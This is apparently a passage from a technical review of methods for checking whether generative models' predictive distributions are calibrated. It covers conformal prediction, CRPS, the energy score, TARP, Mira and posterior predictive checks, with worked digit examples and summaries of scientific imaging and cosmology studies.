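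Separate histograms for odd and even days would show the errors. In the simulated weather, on days with positive μ, 19% of outcomes fall in the highest tenth of the climatological forecast and 1% in the lowest. These percentages are reversed on the other days. Thiele notes that such local tests need more simulations, which may not be feasible in practice.

Another way to use the context is to rank the real digit among the model's completions by a number that depends on both halves of the image, such as how many strokes break off at the boundary between them. Most of Model D's completions would have more broken strokes than the real digit, so the real digit would rank near the bottom.

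### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses the same argument about ranks to correct a model's intervals instead of testing them. In the simplest version, as Haußmann and colleagues describe it, the user keeps N examples out of training and gives each one a score that is large when the model predicts it badly, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome. For an acceptable miss rate δ, the cutoff is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 99 examples and a 10% miss rate, k is 90. The prediction set for a new context contains every outcome whose score is at most the cutoff.

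If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model is. For the model whose predicted standard deviation was 1 instead of 2, using a large set of examples would widen the 95% interval from 1.96 to about 3.92 on each side.

The guarantee holds on average over contexts, so coverage in a single context can be much higher or lower. Suppose the model predicts the mean correctly and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the contexts and 3 in the other half. Conformal prediction based on distance from the predicted mean gives every context an interval of the same width, about 3.85 to each side for 90% coverage. This interval contains almost 100% of the outcomes in the first group but only 80% in the second. Dividing each distance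 by the model's predicted standard deviation would solve the problem if those standard deviations were right. The earlier impossibility proofs imply that no score can ensure correct coverage in every context for every possible distribution.

Conformal prediction also doesn't show how often each member of the set occurs. Suppose the score is one minus the probability of the true digit, and all the examples share the visible half that fits a 3 or an 8. At 90% coverage, Models A and B both yield the set {3, 8}, although only A's probabilities are right. Model D gives every digit the same score, so its set always contains all ten digits, which is valid but useless.

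If a model only returns samples, the user can list only outcomes that have already appeared. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the prediction set include a label that means "everything else". Five draws from Model A miss the true digit about 5% of the time, and five draws from Model B miss it about 29% of the time, so B needs the extra label far more often. The method estimates the chance of a miss from the samples and stops drawing when another sample would reduce it very little. In tests with two language models, it produced fewer sets with the extra label than earlier methods while maintaining valid coverage. A set with that label always contains the truth, so high coverage alone means little here too.

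### The continuous ranked probability score

A proper scoring rule rewards calibration and sharpness together, and the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does so without needing a density:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(y) − 1(x ≤ y)]² dy = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here x is the outcome, 1(x ≤ y) equals one if x is at most y and zero otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first form compares the forecast with the outcome at every threshold y. The second, which holds if the forecast has a finite mean, requires only draws from the forecast. It is the average distance from a draw to the outcome minus half the average distance between two draws. Without the subtracted term, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the median.

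Suppose three completions have 20, 30 and 70 black pixels in the hidden half and the true one has 40. The distances to the truth are 20, 10 and 30, which average 20. The distances between the draws are 10, 50 and 40. Subtracting half their average, 16.7, gives a score of 3.3 pixels, which is an unbiased estimate of the model's score. If the three draws were themselves the forecast, with a probability of one third each, the average distance between draws would also include each draw's zero distance to itself, and the score would be 8.9. Using that version to judge a model makes it look worse than it is, especially with few draws.

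The first form also shows why the score is strictly proper. If G is the true distribution function, the outcome is at most y with probability G(y), so the expected squared difference at that threshold is

[F(y) − G(y)]² + G(y)[1 − G(y)]

The forecaster can change only the first part, which is zero at every threshold only if F equals G. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the score to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler.

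If a 3 counts as 0 and an 8 as 1, the CRPS is the squared difference between the stated probability of an 8 and the outcome. Its average is 0.210 for Model A and 0.294 for Model B. If B gave 8s zero probability, its CRPS would rise only to 0.300, but its log loss would become infinite. For this reason, Gneiting and colleagues recommend the CRPS as a more robust alternative to the log score. In their weather simulation, the CRPS ranked the four forecasters correctly, with scores of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological.

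A good CRPS does not show that a model is calibrated. The second part of the expected score depends on the unknown true distribution, as the entropy does in the log loss, so an evaluator cannot tell how close a score is to the best possible one. A better score can also go with worse calibration. Suppose a forecaster sees μ but states half the true standard deviation. Its 90% interval contains the outcome only 59% of the time, yet its expected CRPS is 0.61, better than the 0.80 of the climatological forecaster, which has correct average coverage. The log score reverses the ranking, with 2.23 nats for the overconfident forecaster and 1.77 for the climatological one.

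### From one number to many pixels

The sum of the CRPS over all hidden pixels depends only on each pixel's own distribution. Suppose two pixels are either both black or both white, with equal probability. A model that chooses each colour independently gives them different colours half the time, but its summed CRPS is 0.5, the same as the correct model's. Similarly, a model of the half-covered digit could give every pixel the right probability of being black, draw the pixels independently, and get the best possible summed score even though its samples are speckled overlays of a 3 and an 8.

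The *energy score* avoids this by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between whole completions:

ES(F, x) = E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

For the two pixels, the energy score is 0.354 for the correct model and 0.427 for the independent one. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite average distance from the origin. Its expected value exceeds the best possible expected score by half the *energy distance* between the model and the truth, which Diefenbacher and colleagues list among the tests for comparing two sets of samples. The score also needs only samples from the model, so people can use it to train models that generate samples without giving a density.

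The energy score penalizes noise far more heavily than log loss does on whole images, but it is not very sensitive to wrong frequencies. Suppose the hidden halves of two images are typically 6 apart if they show the same digit and 7 apart if they show different digits, while pure noise is 14 from everything, including other noise. The expected scores are then 3.21 for Model A, 3.29 for Model B, 3.45 for Model D and 6.93 for Model C. This ranks the models correctly, and Model C, which returns noise 99% of the time, scores more than twice as high as A. But B's score is less than 3% worse than A's, because most of the distance between images comes from differences in handwriting. A model with B's error about the digit could still beat A by modeling pen strokes slightly better. Applying the CRPS to a number that separates 3s from 8s would reveal the error much more clearly.

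### Completing a damaged detector image

*Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) applies several of these checks to a real scientific task. A calorimeter uses a grid of sensors, called towers, to measure the energy of particles from a collision. When some towers fail, physicists need to estimate the energy they would have recorded and know how uncertain that estimate is. Earlier researchers had trained a diffusion model on simulated collisions of gold nuclei, each represented as an image of 24 by 64 towers.

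Raj and Esha generated 1,000 images with this model, treated them as the truth, and hid a square of 8 by 8 towers in each. Four algorithms used the same model to fill the square, with 50 draws per image. The true images came from the same prior the algorithms used, as in simulation-based calibration, so any miscalibration had to come from the algorithms.

All four start from noise and remove it in 8,000 steps, but they use the visible towers in different ways:

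- RePaint inserts a suitably noisy copy of the visible towers at each step, and repeats each step ten times so that the two regions fit together.
- DDNM inserts the exact visible values into the model's current estimate of the clean image.
- DDRM uses a different update, in which a setting controls the share of fresh noise.
- Gradient-guided diffusion (GGD) pushes the whole image towards agreement with the visible towers.

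For each image, Raj and Esha subtracted the average of the draws from the true mean energy in the square, then divided by the standard deviation of the draws. These *z-scores* should have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A larger standard deviation indicates overconfidence. They measured sharpness by the average spread of the draws at a single tower, with a smaller spread meaning a sharper prediction.

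| Algorithm | Average z-score | Standard deviation of z-scores | Spread per tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGD | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.496 |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 0.433 |
| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.495 |
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.497 |

DDRM was the sharpest, so it would have ranked first in a comparison based only on sharpness, but it was also the most overconfident. Its draws had about 4% too much energy on average, and its rank histogram for single towers was U-shaped. Its intervals for the total energy in the square contained the true value less often than they should have at every level.

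DDRM's default setting of 0.85 for the share of fresh noise largely caused the problem. Raising the share to its maximum of 1 made the U shape much stronger, while lowering it made the histograms nearly flat and reduced the bias. Counterintuitively, adding less randomness at each step made the final uncertainty more realistic.

DDNM had the best balance of results. Raj and Esha describe the standard deviation of its z-scores, 1.03, as within about 1.5 standard errors of the ideal value of 1. Its calibration is probably even better than that suggests, because with only 50 draws to estimate each mean and spread, a perfect algorithm would also have a standard deviation of about 1.03 if the mean energies are roughly normal. RePaint's coverage was similarly good, but it took about ten times as long, at 663 seconds per image against 66. DDNM's z-scores also stayed close to the ideal for less violent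 collisions and for squares from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 towers.

GGD shows why single-tower checks are not enough. Its rank histogram for single towers was nearly flat and its spread per tower almost matched DDNM's, but its z-scores for the whole square were clearly too spread out. The cause is probably errors shared by many towers, which do not cancel in the mean but are small compared with the variation at any one tower. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* describes the same effect in weather models, where each variable can have a flat histogram even though combinations of variables do not.

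Another of Raj and Esha's checks depends on the context through the prediction. They fitted a line predicting the true mean energy from the average of the draws. For an exact algorithm the slope is 1, because the truth should rise by one unit on average for each unit the prediction rises. The slope was 1.02 for DDNM, 0.95 for both RePaint and DDRM, and 0.76 for GGD, whose predictions varied too much from image to image. Reversing the fit, to predict the draws from the truth, gives a slope below 1 even for an exact algorithm, because the visible towers do not fully determine the hidden ones. GGD had the highest slope in that direction, 0.83 against DDNM's 0.61, so someone who expected a slope of 1 there would have wrongly chosen GGD.

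These results are still averages over many collisions, so an algorithm could have good coverage overall while being overconfident when a jet of particles hits the dead region and underconfident elsewhere. The study also leaves out any mismatch between the diffusion model and real collisions. Physicists could test for both problems by hiding working towers in real data and examining the images with jets separately.

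## Coverage tests for images and other high-dimensional completions

Coverage tests can also work on whole images. The evaluator replaces the interval with a region of possible completions that the model gives, say, 90% probability, and counts how often the true completion falls inside it. Many different regions hold 90% of the probability, and the choice of region determines which errors the test can find.

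### Highest-density regions

Evaluators usually choose the smallest region with the stated probability, which consists of the completions with the highest density. For each test context, the evaluator draws completions from the model and records the share with a higher density than the truth. If the model is correct, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1 over many contexts. The test detects simple overconfidence. For the half-covered digit, the overconfident Model B's 99% region consists of 3s, so it contains the truth only 70% of the time.

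The method needs the model's density, which rules out generative adversarial networks and, in practice, most diffusion models. More seriously, wrong models can pass the test. Remy and colleagues derive a whole family of them for Gaussian problems, and the earlier example of one parameter θ with one noisy measurement y illustrates the pattern. The correct posterior there has mean y/2 and variance ½. A model with predicted mean wy, where w ≠ ½, has errors with variance ½ + 2(½ − w)². If its predicted variance equals that value, its highest-density regions have the right coverage at every level.

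| Stated mean | Stated variance | Coverage | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y/2 (correct) | 0.5 | Correct | 0 |
| y/4 | 0.625 | Correct | 0.11 |
| 0 (the prior) | 1 | Correct | 0.35 |
| y | 1 | Correct | 0.35 |

Each wrong model has a biased mean and extra variance that compensates for it. The prior is the extreme case, since it does not use the measurement at all. Unlike coverage, log loss separates the correct model from the others.

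Highest-density coverage can also fail as a training objective. Remy and colleagues used it as the only objective when training a Gaussian model to infer eight unknowns from four measurements. The trained model was biased and its predicted distributions were too wide, but its coverage error didn't reveal either problem.

In *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) designed a bias that the coverage test would miss. They shifted each model's mean by an amount that depended on the true value. Over all the test cases, the shifts had exactly the distribution that random errors would have had, so coverage was perfect even though the errors were not random.

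### A ball around a reference point

Lemos and colleagues proposed a different kind of region, which needs only samples. Their test is called TARP, for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points:

1. For a test context, choose a reference point in the space of completions.
2. Draw a ball around it that just reaches the true completion.
3. Find the fraction of the model's draws that fall inside the ball.
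4. Repeat for many contexts and check that the fractions are uniform between 0 and 1.

This is the rank test from the previous section, applied to distance from the reference point. A correct model passes wherever the reference point is.

In the half-covered digit example, the reference point is a real image of a 3. We assume that every 3 is closer to it than any 8, and that noise is further away than any digit. For Model A, the true 3s give fractions between 0 and 0.7 and the true 8s give fractions between 0.7 and 1, so the fractions are uniform overall. For Model B, every true 8 gives a fraction above 0.99, so 30% of the fractions are above 0.99 instead of the 1% expected from a uniform distribution. Model C returns noise 99% of the time, so the ball never contains more than 1% of its draws.

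In real images, the distances of 3s and 8s overlap. If the distances of 3s average 6, those of 8s average 7, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest tenth of the range contains 18% of Model B's fractions, compared with 36% when the digits separate perfectly. A few hundred contexts would still reveal the error, but it becomes harder to detect as handwriting contributes more to the distance.

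TARP detected the bias that highest-density coverage had missed. Lemos and colleagues found consistent results on Gaussian examples with up to 1,000 dimensions. They also tested it on a simplified astronomy problem, reconstructing a 16-by-16-pixel image of a galaxy whose light has been bent by a closer galaxy. With 500 simulated observations and 1,000 draws for each, TARP gave the right coverage for an exact sampler and detected the slight bias in samples from a standard diffusion method.

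The test requires a method that can handle hundreds of contexts. Thiele points out that some methods for inferring a simulator's parameters concentrate their simulations around one observation, which makes such calibration tests impractical.

### Reference points that ignore the context

Model D returns all ten digits equally often, regardless of the visible half. It passes TARP if the reference points don't depend on the visible half either. Over many images, the true digit and D's draws have the same distribution of distances from any fixed point, so the fractions are uniform.

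Lemos and colleagues confirmed this with a model that always returned the prior. It had perfect highest-density coverage and passed TARP with random reference points, but it failed TARP when they placed each reference point near one of the measurements. Such a point is usually close to the truth, so the ball is small and contains too few of the prior's widely scattered draws.

The same change shows that D is miscalibrated. Only a tenth of D's draws are 3s, so if the reference point is a 3 that fits the visible strokes, 70% of the fractions fall below 0.1 instead of the 10% expected from a calibrated model.

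Lemos and colleagues prove that a model is exactly right if it has correct coverage for every rule that assigns reference points to contexts. The proof assumes that the densities are continuous and that the model's density is positive wherever the true density is. Nobody can test every rule, and the theorem does not show which ones to try. They report that the choice of rule made little difference in their Gaussian examples, except for models that return the prior, and they leave users to decide whether that is a risk.

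The choice of reference point can matter much more for images. Suppose the evaluator uses a new pattern of random black and white pixels for each context. Each pixel in the pattern has a one-half chance of differing from the corresponding pixel in any given image, whether that image is a clean digit or noise. The true images and Model C's noise therefore have the same distribution of distances from the pattern, and C passes the test almost perfectly. Using the same pattern for every context would probably reveal C's error, because clean digits share most of their white background, so their distances from that pattern would cluster.

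### Errors that cancel between contexts

Even a good rule produces an average over contexts. TARP still detects the error in the earlier example, where the model swaps the probabilities for two visible halves. Even when the reference point is the same image of a 3 in both contexts, 41% of the fractions fall below 0.3 and only 17% fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

Errors in opposite directions can still cancel. Remy and colleagues consider two equally common contexts and a model whose predictions are too wide in one and too narrow in the other. The ball that holds half of the model's probability contains the truth 70% of the time in the first context and 30% in the second. The average is 50%, and in their example the errors cancel at every other level too. Choosing a better rule doesn't solve this, because any single rule would miss some possible pattern of errors.

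Their solution is to combine rules. Suppose a second rule places the reference points elsewhere and finds coverage of 60% and 40%, which also averages 50%. A *patched* rule uses the first rule's reference point in the first context and the second rule's in the second:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rule 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Patched | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

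The patched rule exposes the error because a wrong model's coverage in a context generally depends on where the ball is. A correct model's coverage doesn't, so if changing the reference points in some contexts changes the average coverage, the model must be wrong in at least some of those contexts.

### A loss that vanishes only at the truth

In November 2026, Remy and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective called TARP-CvM, after the Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

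D = E_ψ [ ∫₀¹ (F_ψ(α) − α)² dα ]

Here ψ is a rule that assigns a reference point to each context, and F_ψ(α) is the share of test cases in which the ball contains at most a fraction α of the model's draws. For a correct model this share is α. The formula squares the errors before averaging over randomly chosen rules, so errors under different rules cannot cancel each other. They can cancel in the original TARP test because it pools all the reference points into one curve.

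Remy and colleagues prove that this loss is zero only if the model equals the true posterior in essentially every context. The theorem has three conditions:

- The true and model distributions both have continuous densities that are positive everywhere in the space of completions.
- In every context, the rules can place reference points arbitrarily close to any completion.
- The rules include patches along every flat boundary that divides the space of contexts in two.

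The proof follows the table above. If the loss is zero, every rule has correct average coverage, including the patched ones. Therefore, in almost every context, coverage cannot depend on the reference point. Shrinking the ball to a point then shows that the ratio of the true density to the model's density is the same everywhere. Since both densities integrate to one, they must be equal.

In practice, each rule starts from a rough reconstruction of the completion. The rule divides the batch of contexts in two with a random boundary, then shifts all the reconstructions on one side by one random displacement and all those on the other side by another. Remy and colleagues also add some simpler rules that help training. To make the loss differentiable, they replace the yes-or-no test of whether a draw is inside the ball with a smooth approximation.

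The theorem describes exact averages, which training can only estimate. In the example with two contexts, the patched rule adds about 0.0013 to the loss. For a correct model, the estimate Remy and colleagues use is too high by 1/(6N) on average, where N is the number of contexts in a batch. Their image batches had 8 or 16 contexts, so this bias was at least 0.010, nearly eight times what the patched rule adds. They give an unbiased formula but use the simpler, biased one, and they acknowledge that the bias shifts the best solution slightly.

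### Mira

TARP produces a curve, which makes it hard to say which of two imperfect models is better. Sharief and colleagues developed Mira (Mass in Random Areas) to give a single number instead. For each context, the evaluator picks a random centre and makes a ball just large enough to reach one randomly chosen completion from the model. They then count how many of N other completions from the model fall inside the ball and note whether the true completion does.

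If the model is correct and n of the N draws are inside, the truth is inside with probability

(n + 1)/(N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that the next trial succeeds after n successes in N trials, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. That assumption holds exactly here, because a ball that extends to a random draw is equally likely to contain any share of the model's probability. The ball's score is the probability the formula gives to the actual outcome. With 300 of 400 draws inside the ball, the score is 301/402 = 0.749 if the truth is also inside and 101/402 = 0.251 if it is outside. Mira is the average of these scores over many balls and contexts.

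For a correct model, a ball that holds a share λ of the probability contains the truth with probability λ. With many draws, its score is then λ with probability λ and 1 − λ with probability 1 − λ, so the average is

∫₀¹ [λ² + (1 − λ)²] dλ = 2/3

A higher score is not always better. In a test by Sharief and colleagues, an overconfident model scored about 0.62 and an underconfident one about 0.70. Model B would also score about 0.62 if the centre were a real 3 and every 3 were closer to it than any 8.

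The lowest possible average is 1/2. A model gets this score if the size of the ball makes no difference to whether the truth is inside, as when all its draws form a tight cluster far from the truth. A model whose completions never overlap with the real ones does not necessarily score close to 1/2, although Sharief and colleagues say it does. In their experiments, each coordinate of the centre is a random number between 0 and 1, which for an image means a random shade of grey at each pixel. By symmetry, the distance from such a centre to a clean black-and-white digit has the same distribution as its distance to black-and-white noise. Pure noise would therefore score 2/3, and so would Model D, because these centres do not depend on the context. Using real images that fit the visible strokes as centres would reveal both failures.

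Sharief and colleagues state that a score of 2/3 is necessary for a correct model but not sufficient. One reason is that errors can cancel in the average. For example, a model that scored 0.62 in the 42% of contexts where it was overconfident and 0.70 in the 58% where it was underconfident would average 2/3. They also give a version that they prove to be sufficient. It uses only the balls that contain the truth and compares the full distribution of scores with the ideal one. But the proof shows only that the truth's rank is uniform when all contexts are pooled, and a model that is too wide in one context and too narrow in another can meet that condition.

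Mira has worked well on some realistic tasks. When Sharief and colleagues had two models generate MNIST digits with a given label, a diffusion model scored close to 2/3 and a variational autoencoder, whose digits looked worse, scored about 0.56. In another test, they reconstructed galaxies under four combinations of assumptions about the type of galaxy and the amount of noise, and the correct combination scored closest to 2/3. But this test used only 16 true images, and their formula for the standard error, √(1/(18L)) for L true completions, gives 0.06. An evaluator would need about 2,200 true completions for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

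One of their comparisons with other methods is unconvincing. They rotated the samples from a two-dimensional posterior by 40 degrees around its peak and report that Mira detected the change, with a score of 0.695, while three other measures did not. But as they describe the problem, the prior and the noise are equally wide in every direction, so the posterior is circular and rotating it changes nothing. The score was less than two standard errors above 2/3 and was probably a chance deviation.

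### Three imaging problems

Remy and colleagues tested their loss on diffusion models for three scientific problems. The first is reconstructing the initial swirling of a fluid from a coarser picture of its later state, using the Navier–Stokes equations. The second is inverse scattering, which recovers the structure of cell nuclei from the waves they scatter. The third is reconstructing MRI scans of knees from a quarter of the usual measurements.

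All the models were strongly overconfident after ordinary training, with Mira scores between 0.51 and 0.61. Remy and colleagues then continued training in four ways. They judged calibration mainly by Mira, since using TARP alone to evaluate a loss based on TARP would have been partly circular. The calibrated band is the range around 2/3 that sampling noise would explain. The last three columns give the accuracy of the average of 32 draws in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which higher is better:

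| Added to ordinary training | Problems in the calibrated band | Navier–Stokes | Scattering | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 28.22 | 29.79 | 37.47 |
| Energy score | Navier–Stokes | 29.26 | 29.72 | 37.79 |
| CRPS for each pixel | Navier–Stokes | 29.23 | 29.71 | 37.75 |
| TARP-CvM | All three | 27.88 | 29.64 | 36.68 |

Only TARP-CvM reached the band on all three problems. On scattering it scored 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the energy score and 0.57 for the CRPS, although both are proper scores.

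On Navier–Stokes, however, the energy score looks like the better choice. It also reached the band, and its average reconstruction had a relative error of 20.6%, compared with 23.5% for TARP-CvM. Its draws were also less spread out, so it should be preferred under the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. The main evidence against it is that its TARP coverage error was at least 0.17, compared with 0.11.

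Remy and colleagues suggest that the extra spread from TARP-CvM may partly compensate for errors in the mean. Wrong models can pass highest-density coverage tests in the same way. The theorem rules this out when the loss is exactly zero, but training can stop before then. In a Gaussian example, they found that when training gets stuck with the wrong mean, TARP-CvM restores coverage by widening the distribution, whereas the energy score hardly responds to the spread. The user then gets a poor reconstruction with uncertainty that reflects its error, which is better than an overconfident one but is not the true posterior.

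Being in the Mira band did not guarantee good coverage either. The TARP coverage error is the average gap between actual and stated coverage over all levels, and it cannot exceed 0.5. On scattering, TARP-CvM had the lowest error of the methods tested, at 0.28. The model was still badly calibrated by this measure, because the error would be only 0.25 if every ball that reached the truth held exactly half of the model's draws. On MRI, the two measures ranked the methods differently. The energy score had the lowest coverage error but remained overconfident according to Mira.

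Some of the calibration also depended on the sampler. Remy and colleagues trained with samples generated in 20 denoising steps. With 100 or 500 steps, the Navier–Stokes and scattering models stayed in the band, but the MRI model fell outside it and scored lower than the model without a calibration term. The MRI model had apparently learned to compensate for the errors of a short sampling run. An evaluator should therefore test a model with the sampler settings its users will use.

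The theorem does not strictly cover Navier–Stokes, because the measurements have no noise and the true posterior therefore has no ordinary density. MRI has the same problem, but Remy and colleagues solved it there by measuring distances only in the directions that the measurements do not determine. They also tested TARP-CvM on four problems with only one or two unknowns. Ordinary training already produced nearly calibrated posteriors on these problems, and TARP-CvM made little difference. It matched an existing method that needs the model's density.

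### A classifier for one context

A *local classifier test* aims to judge a model in a single context. The evaluator trains a classifier on real and generated completions together with their contexts, as in the paired version of the classifier two-sample test, then applies it to the model's completions for the context of interest. If the model's distribution is correct in that context, the classifier should give each completion about a 50% chance of being real. Retraining the classifier with shuffled labels shows how far these probabilities would stray from 50% by chance.

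With equal numbers of real and generated pairs, an ideal classifier would give Model B's 3s a 41% chance of being real and its 8s a 97% chance. These probabilities show that the model produces too few 8s for this visible half, an error that averaging over contexts could hide. But a trained classifier's data includes at most one true completion of that exact half, so its estimates depend on what it learned from similar contexts.

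Sharief and colleagues argue that such a classifier loses power in many dimensions. In their example, the true posterior has 50 dimensions and the same mean and variance as the Gaussian model, but heavier tails. The local classifier test did not detect the difference. They state that Mira did, but its score was 0.646 with an uncertainty of 0.025, which is less than one standard error below 2/3, so the example does not show that Mira does better.

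### Coverage at one true value

Coverage tests for simulators average over parameters drawn from the prior, but a scientist studies one universe with one true value. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, examined how this difference affects estimates of f_NL, which measures how far the early Universe's density fluctuations departed from a Gaussian pattern. They trained a neural network to infer f_NL from the distribution of dark matter clumps in 800 simulations, and used rank tests and TARP to check and tune it. Then they ran it on 1,000 new simulations that all had a true f_NL of zero, and compared it with a conventional method that assumes Gaussian data.

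The network's 68% intervals contained the true value in only 58% to 62% of the simulations, depending on which statistics of the clumps it used. The conventional method's intervals contained it in 70% to 73%. The two methods agreed closely on the best estimate but much less on its uncertainty. For the power spectrum, which measures the strength of clustering at each scale, the rank correlation between the methods across simulations was 0.97 for the posterior mean but 0.48 for the posterior standard deviation.

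Coverage at one true value can differ from the stated level even if the posterior is exact. In the one-measurement example, the correct 68% interval contains the truth 84% of the time when θ is 0 but only 28% of the time when θ is 2, and its coverage averages 68% over the prior. Alokda and colleagues acknowledge this, so they use their coverage figures only to compare methods. Their conventional method is also an imperfect reference, because it assumes Gaussian data, and that assumption passed all their statistical checks only for the power spectrum. But the gap was just as large there, at 58% against 71%.

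Their most persuasive result came from giving each method both the power spectrum and the bispectrum, which describes how triples of waves in the density are related. More data should usually narrow the posterior. The combination was at least as precise as the better of the two statistics alone in 84.3% of the simulations with the conventional method, but in only 6.7% with the network, even though the network had passed the coverage tests.

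Alokda and colleagues call the network underconfident on the combined data, but its 68% intervals contained the truth only 62% of the time. The network seems instead to have failed to use some of the information in the data, which made its intervals wider and its estimates less accurate. Average coverage cannot detect this, because a model that uses only part of the data can be perfectly calibrated. When Alokda and colleagues chose the training settings by the network's loss instead of by coverage tests, combining the data helped in 19.8% of simulations, up from 6.7%.

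## Posterior predictive checks

Rank and coverage tests compare one true completion at a time with a model's samples. A *posterior predictive check* compares whole datasets. The evaluator chooses a *discrepancy* d, a number that summarizes a dataset, such as its average, its largest value or the model's log loss on it. The model then generates many artificial datasets of the same size, known as *replicates*. The p-value is the share of replicates whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of the real data:

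p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_obs) | y_obs )

For each replicate, the evaluator draws one parameter value from the posterior and uses it to generate a whole dataset. A p-value near zero means the real data are more extreme than almost all the replicates.

### Fitting and testing on the same data

The usual version of the check uses the same data to fit the posterior and to compute the discrepancy. Moran, Blei and Ranganath, in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show that such a check can miss a badly wrong model. Suppose the model assumes normal data with a known variance and an unknown mean, and the discrepancy is the average of the data. With a reasonable amount of data, the fitted model centres its replicates on the observed average. About half of them therefore have a larger average, and the p-value is close to 0.5 whatever the data look like, even if they come from a Cauchy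 distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample average does not converge as the sample grows.

A p-value is calibrated if, when the model is correct, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated datasets, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5% of them. Earlier researchers had proposed rescaling p-values to achieve this. But in this example the rescaled p-value is uniform for both normal and Cauchy data, so it still can't detect the wrong model.

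Moran and colleagues instead split the data. Their *holdout predictive check* fits the posterior to one part, y_obs, and computes the discrepancy on the other, y_new:

p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

They prove that this p-value is calibrated for large datasets if the discrepancy is approximately normal and some regularity conditions hold. In the example, the averages of the two parts should differ by roughly √(2/n) if the data are normal with variance 1 and each part has n points. For Cauchy data, the typical difference does not shrink as n grows, so with 100 points in each part, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject the normal model about 91% of the time.

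The holdout check also detected overfitting in a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics with their own word frequencies. Moran and colleagues fitted such models to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 even at 1,000 topics, by which point the model was memorizing the data, while the holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics. When they fitted a linear model to data from a nonlinear process, the ordinary check rejected the model 12.6% of the time and the holdout check 63.2%. Splitting the data leaves less for fitting and less for checking, and the p-value depends on which items go into which part.

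### A reference level for log loss

With log loss as the discrepancy, the check compares a model's loss on real data with its loss on its own samples, a reference level that held-out likelihood alone doesn't provide. The overconfident Model B and a perfect model of a digit with four equally likely completions both have a log loss of about 1.39 nats on real digits. On their own samples, the perfect model's loss is still 1.39 nats, but Model B's is only 0.056.

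Suppose ten hidden digits with the same visible half turn out to be seven 3s and three 8s. If we score only the identity of the digit, counting noise as one more category, the results are:

| | Average loss on the real digits | Average loss on the model's own output | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (correct) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.62 |
| Model B (99% 3s) | 1.389 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Model C (99% noise) | 5.216 | 0.062 | Below 10⁻²⁰ |
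| Model D (ignores the context) | 2.303 | 2.303 | 1 |
| Even model (50% 3s) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |

Ten digits are enough for B to fail, because it would produce three or more 8s in ten digits only about once in 9,000 attempts. But D and the even model pass, because each gives the same probability to every digit it can draw, so its loss is the same whichever of those digits come up.

Model C also passes if the loss covers all the pixels. Its noise has a loss of about 272 nats per completion. If the correct model's loss on a real completion is 50 nats, C's is about 55, so the real digits have a far lower loss than C's noise and the p-value is close to 1. A two-sided check, which also treats values near 1 as a warning, would catch this. Moran and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when their check did not reject topic models with too few topics. They explain that an overly simple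 model spreads its predictions widely, which makes its misfit hard to detect.

### Models that expose only their predictions

The standard procedure requires draws from the posterior, but a language model given examples in its prompt provides only predictions. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) address this by having the model extend the examples with its own samples. A long enough dataset contains nearly the same information as the parameter that generated it, so the extended dataset can replace the hidden parameter, which they call an explanation.

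Suppose the share of 3s in a sequence of digits is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The model generates a digit, adds it to its context, updates its prediction and generates another. After hundreds of digits, the share of 3s will be close to 90% in about half of the runs and close to 50% in the rest, so each run in effect draws one hypothesis from the posterior.

Their *generative predictive p-value* takes n real examples and a separate set of real test examples, and works as follows:

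1. Have the model generate further examples, adding each to the context, until the context contains N examples.
2. Keep this extended context fixed and generate n new examples from it independently. These form a replicate.
3. Compute the model's average loss on the replicate and on the real test examples, both given the extended context.
4. Repeat the first three steps M times, and report how often the replicate's loss was at least as large as the test loss.

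A cheaper version omits the first step and uses the original n examples as the context throughout.

Jesson and colleagues prove that with an infinitely long extension, the p-value equals the one from a posterior predictive check with access to the posterior. The theorem requires a hidden explanation to exist, which de Finetti's theorem guarantees if the model is *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability it gives to a set of examples does not depend on their order. The model must also be *identifiable*, so that different explanations produce different distributions of data. Doob's theorem then ensures that the posterior concentrates on the explanation that produced the data as the dataset grows. The remaining conditions are technical, such as a finite average log-likelihood. Jesson and colleagues leave the error from a finite extension to future work. This error could be considerable when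 the extension is short. In the digit example, seven 3s in ten generated digits would favour a share of 0.5 over 0.9 by only about two to one.

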